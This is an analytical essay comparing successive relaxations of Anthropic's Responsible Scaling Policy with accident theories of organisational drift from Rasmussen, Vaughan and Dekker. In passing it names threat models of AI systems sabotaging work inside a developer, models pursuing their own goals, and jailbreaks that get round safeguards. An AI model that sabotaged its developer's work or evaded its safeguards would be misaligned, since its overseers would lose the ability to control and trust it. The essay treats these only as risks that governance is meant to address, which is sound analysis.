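# Publicly announced relaxations of AI safety commitments and the theory of unnoticed drift

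## Safety frameworks, and two theories of how safety margins shrink

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take once a model has them. Several of these companies have since loosened their original commitments. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a third version. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger that would make Anthropic stop training past a certain threshold of ability unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy has no such trigger. Anthropic (2026) announced the change in a public post that discussed the reasoning behind it, and keeps earlier versions of the policy online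 beside the current one.

Safety science, which studies how accidents happen in fields such as aviation, shipping and the chemical industry, has an influential account of organisations that approach disaster by small, reasonable steps without noticing. The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen turned this account into a general model in 1997. A year earlier, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan had reached a closely related conclusion in a book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Both wrote about organisations under pressure from cost and competition, and an Anthropic executive gave competition as part of the reason for the new policy. But a company that publishes a numbered version, a list of changes and an explanation has clearly noticed that it changed a rule, so it is unclear whether the theory still applies. This matters because better information about where they are can help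 people who don't see that they are drifting, but it will do little for people who have knowingly chosen what to give up.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

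The central element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies had thresholds, and most of the thresholds concerned help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research itself. In OpenAI's framework, which takes the usual form, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

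Each threshold comes with required safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Others limit who may use the model and what it will do for them. OpenAI requires safeguards for a "High" model before release. It requires them for a "Critical" model during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model.

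A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or deploying a model until its safeguards are ready. In December 2025, before Anthropic's revision, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic called its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risk below acceptable levels. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the danger.

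All of this depends on testing, since a threshold has no effect until someone finds that a model has crossed it. The policies were less complete on this point. Nine specified when or how often the developer would run its tests. Seven stated an intention to test in a way that draws out a model's full abilities, so that a poor test does not make the model look less capable than it is.

Developers both write and interpret their safety frameworks, and much of the wording leaves room for judgement. Someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to decide whether the help a model gives a novice is "meaningful" or whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is young, while xAI and Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, relied more on numerical benchmarks. A developer can therefore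 loosen a framework by rewriting it or by interpreting the same words more leniently, but only a rewrite will appear in the changelog.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is an example of how much the developer controls. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outside participants in its reward programme for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic set the goal, decided that its own report would judge the result, and marked the goal complete in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The company may well have met the goal, but nobody outside it had a formal part in judging that. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment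 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised the same concern about the roadmap and the risk reports that came with it, which it found increase transparency but rely largely on self-reporting.

Developers also revise their policies. All twelve policies provide for this, though not all include thresholds or pause commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, pointed out on the day of the release that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. The company had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The author acknowledged that readers could easily have thought Anthropic could not change its commitments.

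The law has begun to limit this freedom, but only partly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them define its thresholds. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached. Under both, developers still write their own frameworks. Outsiders can track the edits, at least at Anthropic, whose policy page lists current and prior versions along with redlines, which are copies of the text with the changes marked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

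### Rasmussen's model of migration

Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control systems for hazardous process plants. Accident records led the group to study the operators, then the people who arrange the operators' work, and eventually managers, regulators and legislators. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats all of these people as levels of one system meant to keep a dangerous physical process under control.

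Accident reviews often name "human error" as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, but Rasmussen thought this figure explained little. No instruction foresees every local circumstance, so workers always have choices to make, and in practice they never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by working exactly to rule. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will therefore find one, and the person who broke it will often have followed established practice. Rasmussen drew on court reports on the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Zeebrugge ferry and the Chernobyl reactor. He argued that the organisations had moved systematically towards these accidents under pressure to be cost-effective, and that a coincidence of independent mistakes did not explain them.

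Rasmussen explains the movement by picturing all the ways a group could do its work as a space, with three boundaries around the usable part. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can sustain. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, it takes more effort than the staff can or will give. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or safe operation. Beyond it, people may lose control of the process, and an accident may follow if they cannot step back in time.

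Conditions inside the space change from day to day, and people adjust to them. Rasmussen compares the resulting variation to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random variation alone would not move the group in any particular direction, but two pressures act on it. Workers who try different ways of doing a job learn which of them take less effort, and this moves the group away from the workload boundary. Management also pushes steadily for lower cost, which moves the group away from economic failure. Rasmussen expects that together these pressures will "very likely" turn the random variation into a systematic migration towards the boundary of safe operation, where there is no equally constant pressure in the other direction.

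For example, a maintenance crew might have ten steps to complete on each machine. On a busy night the crew skips one, and the machine runs as well as before. Nobody has decided to accept more risk. The shorter routine was one of many small variations, it saved time, and the crew can use it again on the next busy night, when somebody may find that eight steps are enough.

Organisations push back with safety campaigns, which create what Rasmussen calls a counter gradient. He expects little from campaigns because they work only while they continuously oppose the everyday pressures of the job. He also doubts that extra margin is enough by itself. People tend to adapt to a new safety feature and use up its benefit, as he suggests happened with ships' radar and anti-lock brakes. If the redesign also makes the loss of control more sudden, the real level of safety can fall. He preferred to make the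 boundaries visible to the people who work near them.

That preference helps explain another feature of his diagram, a line inside the boundary of safe operation that marks where the people doing the work believe the limit is. He calls this line the perceived boundary, and the strip between it and the real boundary the error margin. As long as the perceived boundary stays well inside the real one, a group can work right up to the limit it believes in and remain safe. But that belief can shift, and the group may then never cross a line it recognises while the distance between how it actually works and the point of no return (its margin, in the everyday sense) keeps shrinking.

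*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the diagram into a computer simulation and reports that the simulated organisation drifts as Rasmussen described, ending up "flirting with the margin". The model's assumptions therefore do produce the behaviour, but the simulation doesn't test whether real organisations meet them. For evidence that they do, Rasmussen relied on accident investigations, which leave out organisations that felt the same pressures and stayed safe.

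### Why layered defences hide their own decay

In simple activities, a group moving towards an accident often gets some warning. Hazardous industries protect themselves with several safeguards, each meant to hold if another fails, which engineers call defence in depth. Rasmussen observed that this design removes the warning. Where defences overlap, someone who breaches one of them saves time and sees no immediate effect on how the plant runs.

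Meanwhile, somebody in another department may have weakened a different safeguard for reasons just as sensible. How far each can safely go now depends on what the other has done, and neither knows. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time where pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. Eventually an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour triggers an accident. He argued that without that trigger, another would very likely have caused the accident later, which is why investigators so often write that an accident was waiting to happen.

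His example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, the car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987. Rasmussen traces the accident back through a tree of decisions that different people made at different times. Some affected the ship's stability: the shipyard added equipment that made the ship heavier, the designers analysed its stability, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger managers let too many people on board. Others affected how the crew worked in port. Calais and Zeebrugge each had their own berth design. Operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, issued standing orders and put the crews under time pressure. The docking procedure also changed, and the crew worked by patterns and rules of thumb that turned out to be unsafe.

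Each of these people was trying to run one part of the business economically. An analyst could draw the whole tree after the accident, but nobody had that overview beforehand. Rasmussen doubts that anyone in daily operations could have assembled it, because the decision makers worked in separate departments and companies and could not judge the state of defences that also depended on other people's choices.

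Outside bodies could not be relied on to notice the shrinking margin either, because they were subject to the pressure that was eroding it. Rasmussen used investigations of tanker and ferry accidents to draw a second map, of the relations between shipowners, insurers, classification societies (the bodies that certify ships) and governments. The shipping market was depressed in the 1980s, and he argued that competition made insurers and national administrations ineffective as checks, that owners influenced the classification societies, and that owners and classification societies together failed to keep legislators properly informed.

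This kind of decay is hard to see in results, but it can be detected. Rasmussen describes how this is done for nuclear power and similar hazards, where society cannot wait to learn from accidents. Analysts predict how an accident would unfold, engineers build several independent defences, and staff can then check each defence separately during operation against the assumptions of the design. The catastrophes that AI safety frameworks address are hazards of this kind, since developers want to prevent the first one. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work, and it matters a lot whether someone tests each safeguard separately.

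### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

In Rasmussen's account, people in a migrating organisation adapt around the rules. Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster found that people at NASA had followed the rules, which is in a way more troubling. Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed to hold back hot gas. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings on earlier flights for years. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster, by contrast, described managers who, under severe schedule pressure, knowingly took a chance and broke internal rules to launch on time.

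Vaughan at first accepted this picture, and chose the case because she was studying misconduct in organisations. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she came to reject it. In the thirteenth month of the project, she examined the three most controversial rule violations in depth and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. She threw out her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using a NASA archive of more than 122,000 pages.

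The record showed the same sequence repeatedly. After a flight, engineers found damage that departed from the expected performance and treated it as a signal of potential danger. They analysed it and, based on that analysis, redefined it as an acceptable risk. The first time, they set a quantitative standard. After a successful mission, that standard became a precedent, and they judged the next anomaly against it instead of against the original expectation. They came to accept more and more erosion, which Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Managers and engineers made these decisions together, by agreement, and documented each one, so Vaughan could trace the descent.

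She named the process the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as departures from norms becoming ingrained in an organisation. It adds that the engineers made repairs, using a heat-resistant putty as an additional sealant, and that these seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. This explains much of why the departures became accepted.

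Vaughan explains the process with three concepts, none of which she thinks is sufficient by itself. The "production of culture" is the repeating sequence just described, which built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. The "culture of production" is her explanation for why that belief came so easily. NASA had to compete for its budget and had promised an efficient shuttle, and engineers are trained to treat compromise between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. By "structural secrecy" she means that the organisation's structure kept the people who could have stepped in from seeing how serious the problem was. Before each launch NASA held a four-tier review. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. The top tier received a two-page, ten-minute summary that left out the contradictory data.

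The pattern returned in 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had also come loose on earlier flights without disaster. Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated, and her *System Effects* describes how a first departure becomes accepted. People may regard it as normal, or they may have qualms that fade when nothing bad happens. Either way, it sets a precedent. Those who made the decision become committed to it as others learn of it, and newcomers who object may go along once they hear the reasoning. Vaughan offers Enron and professional sport only as likely parallels. She and the investigators closely examined only the two shuttle losses, both at the same agency.

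### Dekker's drift into failure

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human factors in aviation, built on both authors and supplied the name that many people now use, "drift into failure". *Why we need new accident models* defines it as a slow, incremental movement of operations towards the edge of their safety envelope, driven by scarcity and competition. The case he studied is relevant here because the rules changed on paper, with approval, one version after another.

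In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California. A long vertical screw, called the jackscrew, and a nut moved part of the aircraft's tail, and grease kept their threads from wearing away. When the manufacturer, Douglas, launched the MD-80's predecessor in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. Over the following decades, committees of regulators, manufacturers, subcontractors and airlines revised the maintenance guidance.

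| Date | Rule for greasing the jackscrew | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's recommendation | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | Every second "B check" | 700 |
| 1987 | Longer interval between B checks | 1,000 |
| 1988 | No more B checks; every eighth "A check" | 1,000 |
| 1991 | Longer interval between A checks | 1,200 |
| 1994 | Longer interval again | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Separate task card, every eight months | about 2,550 |

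The greasing interval grew more than eightfold overall, but no single step after 1985 lengthened it by more than about 60 per cent. In several of the steps, the committees extended the intervals for a whole class of inspections rather than the jackscrew's in particular, and the greasing interval grew with them. The last revision also changed the unit from flight hours to calendar months, so the rule no longer gave a number of hours.

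The airline also lengthened the interval between tests for wear, in which mechanics measured the play between nut and screw, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550 by 1996. Nobody required the mechanics to record the results over time, and the manufacturer showed no interest in them. At the last test, in 1997, the play was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inch. Six days later, after a second, more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service without new parts. Investigators later recovered the screw from the sea floor and found no evidence that it had been adequately greased at the previous interval, so maintenance had apparently fallen short of even the loosened rule.

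Dekker's explanation rests on uneven feedback. An organisation quickly learns what a longer interval saves, but it has no comparable measure of how much safety it has given up, and each uneventful flight looks like proof that it has given up none. Longer intervals also change what people report. Before 1985, a missed 2,500-hour test could have counted as an incident. By 1996, skipping the test at 2,500 hours was normal practice, even "regulated", so nobody had anything to report.

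One objection applies to all these accounts, including Rasmussen's and Vaughan's. Airlines lengthen maintenance intervals for good reasons, including experience with the equipment, and a study that begins from a crash cannot show how many such extensions did no harm. Vaughan similarly concedes that, after a second disaster, observers see what went wrong but overlook the mistakes that NASA's post-Challenger reforms prevented. A loosened rule is drift only if the safety margin also shrinks, and years without an accident cannot settle whether it has.

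### What the people involved fail to see

The three authors specify what organisations fail to notice as they drift, though they do not all name the same thing. The popular version of the theory is less exact, and holds that organisations drift without noticing.

In Rasmussen's theory, a decision maker in one department cannot see the state of the other defences, and so cannot tell where the safety boundary now lies. He thinks people depart from instructions all the time, often for rational reasons, and he does not suppose they are unaware of doing so.

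In Vaughan's account, everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage and its history but misjudged how serious it was. Managers and engineers were conforming to a standard they had come to share. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes the passage of her 1996 book in which they together developed a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

Dekker goes furthest, saying that people do not stop the drift and "often they do not even see it". Many who repeat him leave out the "often". He adds that insiders may not realise that their decisions have loosened a constraint, or may not think that it matters. Even those who do realise it, he writes, find the consequences hard to foresee and small compared with the immediate gain.

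Four separate things can go unnoticed: a rule change, a shrinking margin, the total distance covered by many small steps, and the new practice's departure from the old standard. A public announcement tells anyone who reads it that a rule changed. A redline also shows the departure from the previous version, but a reader who wants the distance from the original has to add up the changes across versions. Neither document can show how much margin remains. A capability threshold marks the developer's own estimate of where danger begins, so it is a perceived boundary in Rasmussen's sense, and nobody has yet located the real one.

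Announced relaxations may therefore still be drift, because a company can record every change to its rules and yet misjudge, step by step, how close it has come to the boundary. They may be a different kind of failure, in which a company knowingly gives up some safety because its rivals have not stopped. Or they may be a sign that the company still knows where the boundary is, since it has to know its old limit to publish how far it has moved.

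## What Anthropic changed in its scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It logs each revision in a changelog at the end of the policy and on a web page of updates. In late May 2026, it offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 made the largest changes, and readers have to compare each with the previous version to see exactly what Anthropic altered.

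### The 2023 policy and its first rewrite

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements at each higher level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It later explained that this was deliberate, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. The company committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready.

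Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024. Anthropic described it as more flexible and said it kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog lists eleven changes, and the table shows the most important ones.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between full evaluations | Three months | Six months | Weaker |
| Models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help | Automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | A "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation | Weaker |
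| Test method | Fixed numbers, such as 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold buffer below the threshold | General requirements, such as matching the effort of likely adversaries | Vaguer |
| ASL-2 security | Protection against scaled attacks and distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs) | No such commitment | Weaker |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No threshold | A new threshold | Stronger |
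| Internal reporting | No set reports on capabilities and safeguards | Capability and Safeguards Reports, with internal critique and outside expert input | Stronger |

Anthropic gave a reason for each loosening. For example, it had come to believe that the self-copying abilities it first worried about did not call for ASL-3 protection, and that evaluation science was too immature to support a precise buffer.

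The eleven do not include a loosening of the policy's competitor clause, which GovAI found that Anthropic had widened in version 2.0. Under version 1.0, the company could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 allowed it to do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic added that it would then invest significantly in urging the US government to act.

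The clause was in a footnote, but it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Anthropic did not mention the wider wording in the changelog entry for version 2.0 or on the updates page for that day. It said that its changelog described only "the most notable changes", but a change that affected every other commitment was surely more notable than several that it included.

### Three days late

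Along with version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0 in its first year. Anthropic reported four places where it had fallen short of the letter of the policy:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
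- Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that each of these posed minimal risk. It said the extra days taken for the late evaluations had let its teams improve their methods and produce better results. To resolve the issue, it clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it from three months to six. According to the changelog, the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly.

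A three-day delay does not by itself justify adding three months to the interval, so the case for the longer interval depends on whether it leads to better tests. That case is reasonable, because a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. The drawback is that a model may keep improving for twice as long before anyone tests it fully. The policy limits this by also calling for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The longer interval therefore matters most for improvements made after a model's main training, since these can add up without a large increase in compute.

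In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the policy to fit what it had done. It lengthened the interval, rewrote the ambiguous passage and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it changed its practice and started to track such gaps systematically. Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

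### A withdrawn promise and a narrower footnote in 2025

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025 and mostly made the policy more detailed. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically increase the rate of effective scaling.

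In the same version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that commitment, tests for ASL-4 should have existed by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog, although critics have claimed that it did not. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

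The critics still have a point that Anthropic did not announce the withdrawal prominently. Its updates page described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the old one it replaced. The changelog entry for version 2.0 does not mention the old promise either. If Anthropic had already deleted that promise in October 2024, it took more than five months to record the deletion.

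The replacement is weaker because reconsidering a list of thresholds does not require anyone to produce a test. The change also came shortly before the original promise would have mattered, since Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, within two months of withdrawing the promise.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. Previously, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. An amended footnote excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee acting alone, or an employee without special skills whom a state had recruited.

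Anthropic disclosed this on the updates page, where it called the revision minor, and published a redline. In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it thought the exclusion was safe:

- The danger from biological and chemical weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's restrictions, than through theft.
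- Few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the level of risk.
- At the AI research threshold, the concern was mostly that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

These reasons depend on Anthropic's view of the threats, not on what its security could achieve. However, Anthropic first activated the standard later that month, at most 17 days after the narrower footnote appeared. Anthropic may have looked closely at the standard before using it and concluded that part of it was unnecessary. It may also have found that it could not yet stop such insiders. The changelog does not cover whether it could.

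### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole text of the previous version. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that a company pausing alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic's own plans include maintaining ASL-3 protections, extending them to more uses when models reach the threshold for novel biological weapons, and reporting on its risks. Most of the more demanding standards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

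The table shows the main changes, most of which appear in GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Promises to delay that depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment at higher levels of capability | A recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
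| AI research threshold | Two levels, starting with the work of an entry-level researcher | One level, at two years of AI progress in a single year | Weaker |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Narrower |
| Sabotage by AI systems inside a company | No separate category | A category of its own | Stronger |
| Safety goals | General standards for higher levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific but non-binding goals | More specific |
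| Assessment of overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models | Stronger |

GovAI also found that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The company weakened its promises about more capable future models.

Appendix A sets out the promises that depend on competitors. The fullest early wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which followed five weeks later. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. They cover two situations:

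- **Anthropic is ahead.** Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are safe.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

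Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar cost. It does not promise to delay its models in the meantime.

These promises do not cover the case in which rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although it wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic gave this case as its reason for the rewrite and considered it likely enough to prepare for, so the pause commitment no longer applies in the conditions where Anthropic expects to need it.

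GovAI points out that Anthropic's starting position also changed. Under version 2, Anthropic began from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not adopt similar measures. Under version 3.0, it begins from a lower level and has to add more only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. A lack of information therefore now leaves the weaker protections in place instead of the stronger ones.

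### How Anthropic announced the rewrite

In the two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0, Anthropic calls the version a comprehensive rewrite and links to its public post for a summary of the changes. In that post, Anthropic discusses at length which parts of its original plan had worked and which had not, and explains the split between company plans and industry recommendations. The post does not mention pausing, so a reader would have to infer the end of the pause commitment from the statement that Anthropic was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments".

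The policy itself is clearer than the official summary. Its introduction acknowledges that the previous version had committed Anthropic to reducing risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, was the most direct. In a post that GovAI quotes, he called the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic did disclose the change, but its official summary was the least explicit account of it.

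Some smaller relaxations appear in neither the changelog nor the post. GovAI noted that the new policy does not explain why Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggested that Anthropic may no longer think these weapons are likely to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic also removed references to cyber operations, which it had listed only as a capability under assessment and never as a formal category.

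The removal of the AI R&D-4 threshold also went unmentioned, and it mattered more. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case". This document had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments more subjective than it would like.

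Anthropic had responded to this difficulty when it released the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty to produce an affirmative case. The new policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once AI doubles the pace of AI progress, which is a much more advanced stage. The Risk Reports cover some of the same topics, but Anthropic can publish one without showing that the risks are acceptable.

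Other parts of version 3.0 strengthened oversight. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the Risk Report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. In most other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can approve a report by themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a revised procedure for employees who suspect a breach of the policy, which added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries.

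### Four revisions between April and July 2026

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. On 2 April, version 3.1 changed the definition of the AI research threshold after readers pointed out that the wording was ambiguous. "Compressing two years of progress into one" could have meant doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the rate of improvement. A footnote gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

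This reading is the harder of the two to satisfy, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic's two public accounts of the change differ slightly. On its updates page, Anthropic wrote that it did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Version 3.1 also made it clearer that Anthropic can pause whenever it chooses.

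Version 3.2, effective 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. Anthropic must now get the Trust's approval for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, whom it previously chose "in consultation with" the board and the Trust. It must also brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, though that review can be private. Otherwise, an external review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the report heavily.

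On 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. The older wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It also lowers the minimum damage to that of COVID-19.

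With this change, Anthropic made the threshold stricter by lowering the scale of harm that counts, but also looser by raising the ability a model must have, since replacing a leading specialist is harder than giving significant help. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote only that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern", so readers have to consult the redline to see these two effects.

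Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic listed five changes. The most important again concerned the AI research threshold. The earlier text compared the pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 requires progress at double that pace and also at double the fastest extended pace Anthropic has observed without such help. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the earlier text required only that it "could".

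Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed to half its former pace, and that AI tools restored the old pace. The earlier wording's condition on speed is met, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Under version 3.4 it is not met, because the overall pace has not increased. Anthropic explained this case in the changelog and argued that the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which a steady pace would not show. The reason is coherent, but the change is still a relaxation. The threshold determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when external review can become compulsory and when the promises to delay in Appendix A can apply.

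The other four changes in version 3.4 affect the Risk Reports:

- Anthropic had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.
- A report need only describe the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication.
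- Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted something from the public version, which it was already doing.
- Several external reviewers can divide a report between them, provided that at least one of them evaluates each part.

These changelog entries all omit one narrowing of the policy. Under version 3.1, a Risk Report had to cover an unreleased model Anthropic used internally if the model could pose significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds. By version 3.4, only risks from misaligned AI systems and automated research trigger this requirement. A model that was better at helping people make biological weapons would therefore no longer have to appear in a report for that reason until its release. The closest entry is in version 3.3, where Anthropic wrote that it had refined its approach to updates on individual models between reports. The narrowing may be sensible, since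 the public cannot misuse a model it has no access to, though a thief or an employee still could.

Anthropic also records policy changes in its Risk Reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which covers coverage dates, redactions, governance and both revised thresholds. Separate notes describe the report's coverage of unreleased models.

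### After version 3.4

Anthropic decided that it had met the AI research threshold while version 3.4 was still in force. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through the documents for the company's planned share sale. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold by itself.

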